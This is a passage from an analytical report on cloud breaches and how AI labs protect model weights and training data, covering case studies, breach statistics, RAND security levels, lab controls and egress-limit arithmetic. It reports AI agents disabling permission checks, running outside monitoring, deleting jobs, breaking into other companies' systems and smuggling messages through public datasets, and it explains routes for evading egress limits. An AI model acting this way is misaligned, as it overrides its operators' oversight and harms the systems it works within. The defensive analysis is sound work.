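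These attacks therefore don't show that labs' weights are of little interest to attackers. A state that wanted a lab's unreleased model, or a company that the state was helping, would not need to resell anything. It could break in by similar means, copy the files slowly and avoid making requests that appear on anyone's bill. Several of the October victims learned the extent of the damage partly because the thieves spent their money. A theft without such spending could go unnoticed for much longer, and for that reason alone the public record probably includes more thefts of model access than of weights.

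For some purposes, access to a model can also substitute for its weights, because a competitor who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train its own model in some of the same skills. Criminals who sell access may therefore be supplying buyers with strategic aims without knowing who those buyers are.

States can also use what criminals steal. Hudson Rock examined a 195-terabyte file of material from the LiteLLM attack, so copies had spread beyond the people who collected it. A week after that attack, someone poisoned axios, another popular code library, and Google attributed this to a suspected North Korean group. Hartman noted that the group had used an axios maintainer's long-lived token, the type TeamPCP's malware was built to find, but nobody has established where the token came from.

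## What the cases share, where they differ and how common each failure is

In seven cases from 2019 to 2026, outsiders reached private data without breaking any encryption. For each case, the last column of the table names one control that would probably have stopped them, judging by what the companies and investigators have published. The Fireworks row covers only the first break-in.

| Case | First entry | Credential used | Excess permission | Taken or exposed | Time to discovery | One control |
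|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Firewall that relayed outsiders' requests | Temporary credential of the server's role | Role could read card applications | About 30 GB on 106 million people | Almost four months; a stranger's email | Narrower role |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Login with a password from an infostealer log | Long-lived passwords | Wide access to tables in some accounts | Billions of records | Five weeks or more; Mandiant | Second factor at login |
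| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Signed link on GitHub | The link itself | Full control of a whole storage account | 38 TB exposed, no known theft | Almost three years; Wiz | Separate account for public files |
| Nupay, 2025 | Public bucket | None | Anyone could read | 273,160 forms exposed | Up to four and a half months; UpGuard | Block on public access |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Flaws in software that opened uploaded datasets | Server, cluster and administrator credentials | Storage driver could start programs anywhere in the cluster | Five customer datasets, four code repositories | Under three days; its own staff | Rule against programs that ask for control of their server |
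| Mercor, 2026 | Poisoned LiteLLM release | Reportedly a stolen VPN credential | Not published | Up to 4 TB, by the thieves' claim | A week or less | Pinned software version |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Not published | Internal credentials | Not published | Billing data, keys, datasets, incomplete models | Start not published; its own staff | Unclear without the entry route |

No control appears twice in the last column, so a company that fixed only the mistake behind the latest theft would still have been vulnerable to the others. A rule limiting where credentials work would have prevented the most thefts, including Thompson's and the Snowflake ones, because those thieves logged in from outside their victims' networks. But it doesn't protect a public bucket, and OpenAI's agents got past a similar rule at Hugging Face by joining the company's VPN.

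At Capital One, Microsoft and Hugging Face, the credential had permissions its owner didn't need, so removing them would not have disrupted any work. Snowflake's customers had fewer permissions they could remove, because analysts need to read many tables.

Outsiders discovered the first four cases, while Hugging Face and Fireworks discovered their own breaches. The companies in these two 2026 cases may have had better monitoring, but their attackers were also noisy. The two exposures that involved no break-in lasted months or years because nothing happened that could have set off an alert.

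These are also cases that became public, so they over-represent careless thieves and those who wanted a ransom. Google Cloud describes quieter thefts. A group linked to Iran used stolen VPN credentials to keep access to one victim for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data. Another, linked to China, copied source code for at least 18 months before anyone noticed.

### How intruders get in

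The same Google Cloud report has two sets of figures for the second half of 2025 that seem to contradict each other. In one set, which comes from Mandiant's work for its clients, intruders first got in through identity problems in 83 percent of cases.

Among Mandiant's cases, 21 percent began with a compromised supplier or other trusted outside company and another 21 percent with stolen credentials. Intruders tricked people over the phone in 17 percent and by email in 12 percent. Misconfiguration accounted for 7 percent, malicious insiders for another 7, poisoned software for 3 and software flaws for 2. The Capital One and Nupay cases involved two of the best-documented kinds of mistake, but both would probably count as misconfigurations, a fairly small category.

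The other set covers break-ins on Google Cloud itself. The figures for the first half of the year also appear in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025).

| First way in, on Google Cloud | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in third-party software | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21% |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% |

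The two sets differ mainly because they describe different victims. Mandiant's clients use many providers, and many of their cases involve hosted software such as Salesforce, where the customer has no server to patch. The software flaws on Google Cloud were in programs that customers had installed on rented servers and clusters. Many of those intruders wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which any unpatched machine can provide, while the intruders in Mandiant's cases went after data 73 percent of the time. A company that finds a miner on one server may delete the server without calling in investigators such as Mandiant.

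The categories also differ. Google Cloud's credential figure covers weak or missing passwords, while Mandiant's identity figure includes stolen passwords and phone calls to a help desk. Both figures count only the first step of an attack, so the Hugging Face breach would be counted as a software flaw even though nearly every later step used a valid credential.

The reported jump in software flaws is uncertain. The percentages for the first half of 2025 are all consistent with a sample of 34 incidents, and those for the second half with a sample of 81, though larger samples could give the same figures. In a sample of 34, the 2.9 percent attributed to software flaws would be a single incident. Google also gives 2.9 percent both for all software flaws and for the worst kind, which let an intruder run programs, so the true share in the first half may have been higher.

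A single widely exploited flaw can shift numbers this small. In late 2025, intruders were installing cryptocurrency miners through a flaw in the React web framework within about 48 hours of its disclosure. Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud warned against attributing the jump to AI, writing in *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (Security Boulevard, 2026) that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

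Surveys from the summer of 2026 are closer to Mandiant's findings. *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (Coker, 2026) summarises a report by the security company Darktrace on the first half of the year. The report found that attackers were still moving away from malware and software flaws towards identities, now including those of programs as well as people. *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (Campus Technology, 2026) describes a similar shift that CrowdStrike, another security company, traced over several years. Both companies sell products that detect this kind of attack, and neither account gives the percentage of attacks that used each way in.

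Software flaws may still become a more common cause of breaches. Darktrace also said that AI was shortening the time between a flaw being disclosed and attackers using it. In its November study, Datadog concluded that the recent rise in reported flaws had increased the real risk to cloud customers.

### How common the weaknesses are

Datadog's surveys instead measure how many of its customers' accounts and servers have a weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

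Long-lived keys are the most widespread of these weaknesses. Datadog (2025) found an access key more than a year old on 59 percent of AWS users, 55 percent of Google Cloud's service accounts (identities for programs) and 40 percent of applications registered with Microsoft's login service. Datadog (2024) found sensitive permissions on more than 18 percent of rented AWS servers and 33 percent of Google Cloud's, and Capital One's firewall was in roughly the same position. Datadog (2023) found that in October 2023 about one in five users who logged in to AWS's web pages did so without a second factor, as did a similar share at Microsoft.

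Most of these weaknesses never lead to a theft. A company loses nothing from an old key until the key leaks and somebody tries it, so it is easy to put off replacing the key.

### Where the 99 percent claim comes from

Writers on cloud security often say that 99 percent of cloud security failures are the customer's fault. The claim goes back at least to the technology research firm Gartner (2015), which predicted that customers would be at fault for 95 percent of failures through 2020. This was one of ten predictions Gartner made about the coming years.

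Gartner's announcement gave no count of incidents to support the figure. It said only that providers' flaws had caused a small percentage of the incidents at companies using the cloud. Later versions changed both the number and the date. Gartner (2018) said at least 95 percent through 2022, and *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019), a Gartner article, said 99 percent through 2025.

The 99 percent figure was a forecast for the period to the end of 2025, not a measurement. People who repeated it often left this out. *Cloud Security and the Shared Responsibility Model* (2020), from CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, opens with the 95 percent version and credits Gartner without mentioning what it was based on.

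Gartner was mostly trying to reassure executives. Panetta quotes Gartner analyst Jay Heiser telling them not to let "unsubstantiated cloud security worries" hold back their projects. The exact number hardly mattered for that purpose, and the general direction was probably right. Google says that none of the software attacks on its customers in late 2025 breached Google's own infrastructure.

The bigger difficulty is what counts as "fault". Under shared responsibility, customers are responsible for every setting they can change. If a provider designs a confusing setting and a thousand customers get it wrong, that counts as a thousand customer failures and no provider failures. A high percentage of customer failures could therefore mean that providers are very careful, or that they have left customers many ways to go wrong.

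Chuvakin, a former industry analyst, wrote in Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021) that the 99 percent figure "feels right". He saw it as a reason for change, because cloud providers have more money, knowledge and staff for security than their customers. He wanted providers to set customers up safely, guide them afterwards and help insure them against what still went wrong.

### Who was to blame at Capital One

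Amazon told Krebs on Security in 2019 that the cause of the breach was "a misconfiguration of a web application firewall and not the underlying infrastructure". It said its metadata service and permission system had not caused the breach in any way, and listed AWS services that could have helped, including one that finds excessive permissions and another that flags unusual movements of data. Customers had to opt in to most of these services, and many cost extra.

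Evan Johnson, who managed a security team at Cloudflare, thought the mistake was too easy to make. The firewall was a free program called ModSecurity, and its standard rules did not check for request forgery. Johnson said that someone without specialist knowledge of AWS would not have found the danger in any guide to critical settings. Google's cloud already required extra identifying information with each metadata request, and he thought Amazon could do the same, though he acknowledged that this might break many customers' programs.

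Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon that August, arguing that if several organisations make similar errors, it is time to ask whether the technology itself should be safer, according to Compliance Alliance. In October he and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to investigate Amazon. They wrote that the company "knew, or should have known" about the danger and was selling defective services, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a summary from Wyden's office. They attached an email as evidence that Amazon had known. They also pointed out that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections against such forgeries, CIO Dive reported.

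The same argument came back in 2024, when Snowflake blamed its customers' stolen passwords and lack of multi-factor authentication, and critics asked why a company holding that much data had left multi-factor authentication optional.

### What happened after the defaults changed

If defaults drive these mistakes, as critics argue, customers should be slow to adopt a safer setting when it is optional and quick when it is the default. The record at AWS mostly fits this prediction. Three years after Amazon released its safer metadata service as an option, only 7 percent of the servers Datadog monitored enforced it.

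Public buckets followed a similar course. The share of S3 buckets with public access blocked rose from 73 to 79 percent in the year to 2024, and Datadog credited the providers' new defaults. Datadog (2025) reported that the rise was levelling off by the next year. The slowdown is expected if most owners keep the settings their buckets came with, since AWS did not apply the new defaults to existing buckets.

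It is harder to show that safer defaults led to fewer thefts. Google suggests that they explain the falling share of break-ins through weak credentials and misconfiguration, but that share would also fall if other kinds of break-in became more common. If the samples really were 34 and 81 incidents, break-ins through weak credentials rose from 16 to 22 while their share dropped by almost half.

Thieves can also change their methods. Snowflake began requiring a second factor for users of new accounts in October 2024. In the second half of 2025, a group that Google tracks as UNC3944 was still copying data from companies' Snowflake databases into its own S3 buckets. The group gets help desks to reset employees' second factors, which no Snowflake default prevents.

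On this evidence, the blame for the Capital One theft is split roughly in two between Amazon and the bank. AWS's metadata service gave a credential to anyone who could get a plain request relayed to it, and Amazon could have changed that earlier, as its competitors had. Capital One set the credential's permissions. AWS already gave new roles no permissions by default, and Amazon could not have known which files the bank's firewall needed.

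### Failures that no customer could have fixed

Capital One and Snowflake's customers each had a setting that would have stopped the thieves. No customer setting would have prevented the failures reported in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026), by Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI cloud providers. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

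Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers to see whether one customer could reach another's systems. With help from AI models, the team checked for outdated software and wrong settings, using only known flaws, some of them covered by public warnings more than three years old. At some providers, the team could see details of other customers, read their data, or break out of the compartment meant to contain its own programs.

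The worst case involved vCluster, software that gives each customer what looks like a private Kubernetes cluster. The provider had put several customers on the same servers, left software more than two years out of date, and exposed each server's management program to the public internet. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that let one customer run programs in another's space, which they tried only on a second account of their own.

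One of the real neighbours was a well-known company that sells access to open models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps altered the answers. If a user's coding agent ran commands from an altered answer, the attacker could have gained access to that user's computer.

vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) replied that the provider had set up the product against its documentation and explicit advice. SemiAnalysis agrees about the documentation. It is much the same defence that Amazon gave in 2019, except that here the customer who got the settings wrong was itself a cloud provider.

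Another provider's monitoring dashboards used one shared key that could read every customer's records. The dashboard showed each customer only its own records, but anyone who used the key directly could read the rest, including those of banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. A third provider had given the testers a private section of its internal network but left the default section on, so they could see 532 names of machines and connections, some belonging to other customers.

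None of those customers could have prevented this by setting permissions in their own accounts, though they could have chosen another provider or a different kind of rental. Leading AI labs rent whole machines, so no other customer's programs run on them, and generally limit the operator to reading its own systems. Extra layers also helped on several other providers. The testers broke out of a container, the lightest kind of compartment, but a virtual machine, a stronger kind, still separated them from other customers. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

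These results show what can go wrong, but not how many of the 25 providers had each problem. They also aren't thefts, and SemiAnalysis reports no sign that criminals used the flaws. Every provider has either fixed its flaws or confirmed a fix in writing. The October attack on the provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines was a theft of this general kind, though nobody has published how it worked.

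Outsiders uncovered four of the seven cases in the table, so it matters how providers treat people who report flaws. Together is the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues know to pay for such reports. In April 2026, another provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or reword an earlier finding that other customers' machines were visible on its network, because the wording could damage the brand.

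## Which patterns would reach a lab's stored weights

Fireworks is the only company in the seven cases above that has confirmed a theft of model weights, and it described the stolen weights as incomplete. The mistakes in the other cases could also expose a lab's weights if the lab made them on systems with access to those weights. For a leading lab, the most realistic danger is probably an intruder who takes over one of its clusters, directly or through poisoned software. An old staff password, which was enough to breach many of Snowflake's customers, would probably be the least useful to a thief.

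### Where weights are kept and who reads them

A lab keeps many copies of a model. Engineers pick a checkpoint from training, train it further and turn it into a release copy. They often also make smaller versions that store each weight in fewer bits and run faster on the same chips. The servers that answer users' questions need a copy too, so the lab cannot keep the weights offline. OpenAI made this point in 2024, according to Maginative's *OpenAI calls for evolution in AI infrastructure security*.

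Some of those servers belong to other companies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed its main models as available directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. It also had a version for US government work in Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret material.

Programs have to read the weights, so some role can always decrypt them. Few people need the files themselves, though. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it planned to give researchers tools that did not involve direct access to weights. In 2025, labs still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expected labs to move the weights into data centres over time.

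AI agents now also work on some of these clusters. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helpers that ran with permission checks turned off and outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, and Anthropic found out because those jobs had disappeared. Nothing suggests that the agents touched weights, but a copied file would be much easier to miss than deleted jobs.

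### Stealing a model, using it and imitating it

A thief with the weights can run the model on their own chips for as long as they like, whereas a stolen key gives access to the model only until the owner revokes the key. The lab also can't see what the thief does with the model or stop them.

The thief also escapes any restriction that the lab enforces outside the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is on general release, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use. According to ai.rud.is, the difference is that Fable 5 runs behind more classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

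Imitating a model through distillation requires no access to its weights, so controls on storage do not prevent it. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the imitator collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and a model trained on them gets measurably better at tasks such as coding or hacking. If each transcript were 100 kilobytes long, the collection would total one gigabyte, and it would leave the lab as ordinary answers to ordinary requests.

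Labs defend against imitation partly by hiding the model's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. Researchers at Xint used the flaw to move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. An imitator still ends up with a different model, which may be weaker or have only some of the original's skills.

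Anthropic expects stealing weights to become a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model as the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of weight theft uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a lab at each level should be able to stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 2 against professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 against organised crime groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should hold even when such an agency makes the lab a top priority.

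The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the study. Several of these attacks resemble the cloud thefts. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists wrong settings, extra copies of data with weaker protection, and alternative ways of logging in as ways to bypass a lab's main defences. Capital One's firewall, Microsoft's signed link and Snowflake's password-only logins would all fit on that list.

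By this measure, most of the thefts described so far were low-level. Paige Thompson acted alone, and the Snowflake group bought its passwords, so a lab that has really reached level 3 should be able to stop both.

Level 5 is harder to reach. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post explaining Anthropic's revised safety policy, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026), a first draft of what level 5 would require, approximates government practice where private methods might fall short and notes where governments may have to take part.

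RAND has since applied a similar five-level scale to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. A lab can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The theft from Mercor mainly threatened this know-how.

### Anthropic's published controls

In May 2025 Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls for protecting weights.

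One defense is two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval.

Another limits the rate of egress, meaning data leaving a network, from the systems that hold weights. Weights are very large, so a low limit makes them slow to steal and the attempt easier to spot. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until an intruder already deep in its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed.

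By February 2026, Anthropic listed ten main controls, some of which address methods used in earlier thefts. It rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials, which would have stopped Thompson from using hers at home. Only company-managed, approved devices can log in to systems containing weights, which would have stopped the Snowflake thieves. Cloud rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control. Without such a rule, a thief could copy them from the lab's bucket to an outside bucket without downloading them.

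Anthropic's plans from 2024 also included fake weights as decoys. An intruder's request for a real model can look normal in the logs, but legitimate programs have no reason to open a decoy, so even one request for a decoy strongly suggests an intruder.

The company tightened its systems again in 2026. From April it cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and it set its clusters to block outgoing connections by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

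ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, a small number of groups with similar resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders broadly, as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which includes many of the people best placed to steal the weights. Originally, the only insiders the policy excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3.

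Anthropic has also considered keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that this would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would slow the work, and planned to run some model-serving systems in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a wider list of security improvements by July 2027.

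### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect". Its measures at that time included approval by more than one person, private network links and limits on outbound traffic, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. OpenAI also had detection methods that it did not describe. In 2025 it went further, keeping internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection and limiting staff to projects they were cleared for, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

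OpenAI's newer statements are mostly about containing its own models, but the same barriers would slow a thief. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now isolates programs that run untrusted code and has reduced standing permissions. It designed its networks so that breaking into one program or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet. In August 2026 it was still moving work into these environments, and a significant number of jobs on its Astra models were still paused because they did not yet meet the new rules.

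The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend a RAND security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. They adopt the aim of each level but not RAND's detailed lists of measures. Google can therefore choose its own methods, but outsiders have less to check them against.

### What outsiders have tested

Most of these claims come from the labs themselves. Anthropic said in 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, and that it regularly hires penetration testers, who try to break in as an attacker would. It gave no results. In its August 2026 report, it blacked out its caveats on six of the ten main controls without identifying the six. This is sensible because a list of gaps would help thieves, but readers can't tell whether the gaps affect the controls they are relying on.

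The best-documented outside test at Anthropic covered the system that monitors its internal AI agents, not the storage of its weights. A staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking that system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it used internal and external teams of hackers to test its controls. The July 2026 agents later got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

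### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second.

The same arithmetic works for the data in the earlier cases:

| Data | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second |
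|---|---|---|---|
| Private test file taken through Hugging Face | 731 MB | Under a second | 1 minute |
| Capital One's records | 30 GB | 24 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Nupay's exposed bank forms | 210 GB | 3 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| **Model with a trillion one-byte parameters** | **1 TB** | **13 minutes** | **22 hours** |
| Mercor's data, by the thieves' claim | 4 TB | 53 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Microsoft's exposed account | 38 TB | 8.4 hours | 35 days |

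This model is more than thirty times the size of the data stolen from Capital One. But the thieves at Mercor claimed to have taken four times as much data as the model contains, so a terabyte is not too much to steal when nobody limits the transfer speed.

An egress limit only slows a theft, so someone still has to notice the theft before it finishes. To keep a thief from finishing within a day, the lab would have to keep outgoing traffic below about 93 megabits per second. If the theft could go unnoticed for 117 days, as Thompson's did, the limit would have to be about 0.8 megabits per second.

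A limit also works only on the route it covers. Thompson's copies never crossed the bank's network, so a limit on the bank's own connections would not have slowed them. A lab therefore has to make the bucket refuse requests from outside its network, so that a thief has to bring the weights out through that network, where the limit applies.

Servers that answer users need to send data out, but surprisingly little of it. Models write in tokens of about four characters, so a service producing a million tokens a second sends roughly 32 megabits of plain text per second. A thief who disguised weights as one percent of that text would need more than nine months to send a terabyte. In practice, a limit on outbound data has to be looser, because images, large files and the overhead of millions of connections take up much more bandwidth than text.

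Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the answers leaving its servers came from a particular set of weights. It is meant to ensure nobody has tampered with the answers, but it should also make it harder to hide stolen data among them.

### Smaller copies

A thief could take a compressed copy of the weights instead of the original. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the model to 500 gigabytes, often with little loss of quality. An intruder who controls the lab's chips could compress the weights before sending anything out, and labs often already have compressed versions for their own use.

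Suppose a lab limits egress so that copying one terabyte takes 30 days, and expects to discover any theft within 20 days. A copy half that size would be out in 15 days. The lab should therefore base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing, which may be a smaller model from the same family.

A checkpoint's file size can also overstate how much a thief would need to copy. A checkpoint saved for restarting training usually contains extra values for each parameter, which the training program needs but a user does not. The file may be several terabytes, with the weights making up only a fraction of that.

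In January 2024, someone posted online a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The model's roughly 70 billion parameters take up about 44 gigabytes at five bits each, which a connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer in about an hour. Mistral had given the customer its own copy, so limits on Mistral's network would not have prevented the leak.

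### Weights that have already escaped

The best-known theft of model weights by an intruder happened in October 2022 at NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures. The intruder got into the company's GitHub account and other code repositories. Its image model soon spread on file-sharing networks, and NovelAI could not get it back. Image models of that generation took up only a few gigabytes, so people could store them next to source code and download them almost as easily.

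The weights of Meta's first LLaMA models leaked in March 2023 without a break-in. Meta had sent them to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

The Fireworks theft and the Hugging Face token that Wiz found on GitHub are the closest to the cloud cases, though nobody has reported that a thief used the token.

In each of these cases, the weights were in a place meant for code or sharing, or with another company. None involved the main store of a leading lab's newest model. This is only weak evidence that the main stores are better protected, because a state that stole such a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

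### A stolen server credential

To repeat Thompson's theft, an attacker would have to make one of the lab's internet-facing servers return its credential, and that server's role would need permission to read the weights and use their encryption key. The storage service would also have to accept requests from outside the lab's network, or the attacker would have to get the files past the egress limit.

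Capital One made mistakes of this kind while protecting many kinds of sensitive data. A lab has an easier job because it can keep its most valuable weights in a few buckets and review every role that can open them. An exact repeat of the Capital One breach is unlikely at a lab with Anthropic's published controls, but much more plausible at a small AI company that gives all its programs one broad role.

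The servers that run the model are more dangerous, because their role must be able to read the weights. Attackers can reach them indirectly, since every user's request ends up there. Nevo's list includes flaws in machine-learning software and prompts that make a server run an attacker's code. An attacker could also start on a less important server and spread, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

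Two-party control might not stop an attacker who controls a cluster that serves a model, because it governs employees' requests, and a serving program has to load weights without human approval. Rules that tie the role to approved networks would not help either, since the attacker is already inside one. The remaining defenses are isolation between the cluster's programs, the egress limit and the chance that someone notices the attack.

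For these reasons, taking over a cluster is probably the most likely way for an outsider to copy a leading lab's weights. The attacker has to be skilled, or use AI agents with similar skill, and at least two of the lab's defences have to fail.

### A stolen staff password

At a company with Snowflake's old rules, a thief would have needed only an engineer's password from an infostealer log. At a lab that requires hardware keys and approved devices, the password alone would not complete the login. Even after logging in, the thief would need a colleague's approval, because the account would have no standing access.

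An attacker could instead take over the engineer's laptop while the engineer is working. The laptop is an approved device, the engineer has already used the hardware key, and a colleague may have just approved a request for access. Anthropic tries to prevent this by allowing only approved software to run on staff computers, which stops much malware. An attacker who got through would still have access for only a limited time and would have to send the weights out slowly.

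The more ordinary danger is an exception to a company's security controls. The company might have an old system that accepts passwords, a contractor whose laptop it doesn't manage, or a help desk that resets a second login factor over the phone. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, and any large company would probably have to list the same one. An attacker with only a stolen password is very unlikely to reach a leading lab's weights, but a stolen password combined with a forgotten exception might provide the first foothold for the cluster route.

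### An open bucket or a signed link

If a lab accidentally made its weights public, anyone could download them without breaking in. This is unlikely to happen to the lab's main store, because someone would have to turn off the default protections, and a customer-managed encryption key would still block anonymous access.

Signed links are riskier, because they work even on private, encrypted storage. A researcher might create one to send an unreleased model to an outside tester, and give it access to a whole folder and a distant expiry date. If the link ended up in public code, as Microsoft's did, anyone could download the weights, and the cluster's egress limit would not apply because the storage service would send the files directly. Restricting the storage to requests from approved networks would prevent this, but the outside tester could no longer use the link, and people would be tempted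 to put the files somewhere easier to share from.

The weights likely to be stolen are therefore extra copies, such as a compressed version made for a test, a model that a partner needed quickly, or a checkpoint moved to a spare account to free up space. This is the most likely way for a lab to lose weights to an unskilled stranger, though the lab would more often lose a secondary model than its best one.

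### A supplier's mistake

Suppliers of training data do not need weights, so a theft like the one at Mercor should not expose any. An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 tested this fairly directly. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed any weights. The supplier's system had been set up only to allow use of the model.

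Software suppliers are more dangerous, because their code runs inside the lab. The programs that train and serve models depend on many shared libraries, and a malicious release of any one would run with the permissions of the program that installed it. The malware in LiteLLM collected cloud keys and cluster tokens, which an attacker needs to start on the cluster route.

Poisoned software would expose weights only if the lab installed the bad version before anyone spotted it, on a machine with access to weights or useful credentials, and the malware then sent out what it found. Pinning software versions usually prevents the installation. Clusters that block outgoing connections by default should stop the malware from sending anything out, since malware like LiteLLM's sends data to an address the lab hasn't approved. An attacker can get round this by using a service the lab does allow, much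 as OpenAI's agents passed messages through public datasets. Poisoned software ranks close behind a direct attack on the cluster, and it is harder for a lab to rule out because the flaw can be in code that hundreds of other companies have also accepted.

### A weakness at the hosting company

A hosting company's failure can expose weights even if the lab has configured everything correctly. This has already happened at Fireworks, to models that smaller companies trained on its platform. Testers at SemiAnalysis got into other customers' systems at several AI cloud providers. They did not look for weights, but an intruder with the same access might have found some.

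Because leading labs generally rent whole machines, an attacker would have to get into the provider's management systems or be one of the provider's own staff. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including second approvals, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. OpenAI promises hardware-backed security at the sites it builds with governments. A lab can write these duties into a contract, but it can't monitor how well a host performs them as closely as it can monitor its own systems.

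*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, disputes that Anthropic can meet its own standard here. ASL-3 is supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post counts teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. All three companies host Claude models, and two compete directly with Anthropic. The post offers no evidence that any of them has tried to take weights, and they would risk a great deal if caught. But it identifies a real gap, because network rules and second approvals on the lab's side do little against somebody who controls the machine. Hardware that decrypts weights only for approved software would help more, as long as the lab can trust the chip.

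Criminals are unlikely to reach a leading lab's weights this way, since they would have to break into one of the largest cloud companies or a provider the lab has vetted. A state agency has more time and better tools, and could look for the weakest of several hosts. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

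## Which patterns would reach a lab's training data

A thief would probably find it easier to steal a useful part of a leading lab's training data than a usable copy of its weights. A lab can keep its weights in a few guarded storage buckets, but many employees, programs and other companies handle its training data. The most likely route is through a supplier. Thieves have already taken training data that way, using the storage key that Cursor had given to Fireworks.

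### Six kinds of training data

Labs publish little about their datasets. When a California law on training data took effect, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* does list types of sources, including public data, data from partner companies, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data generated by models. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, has a similar list.

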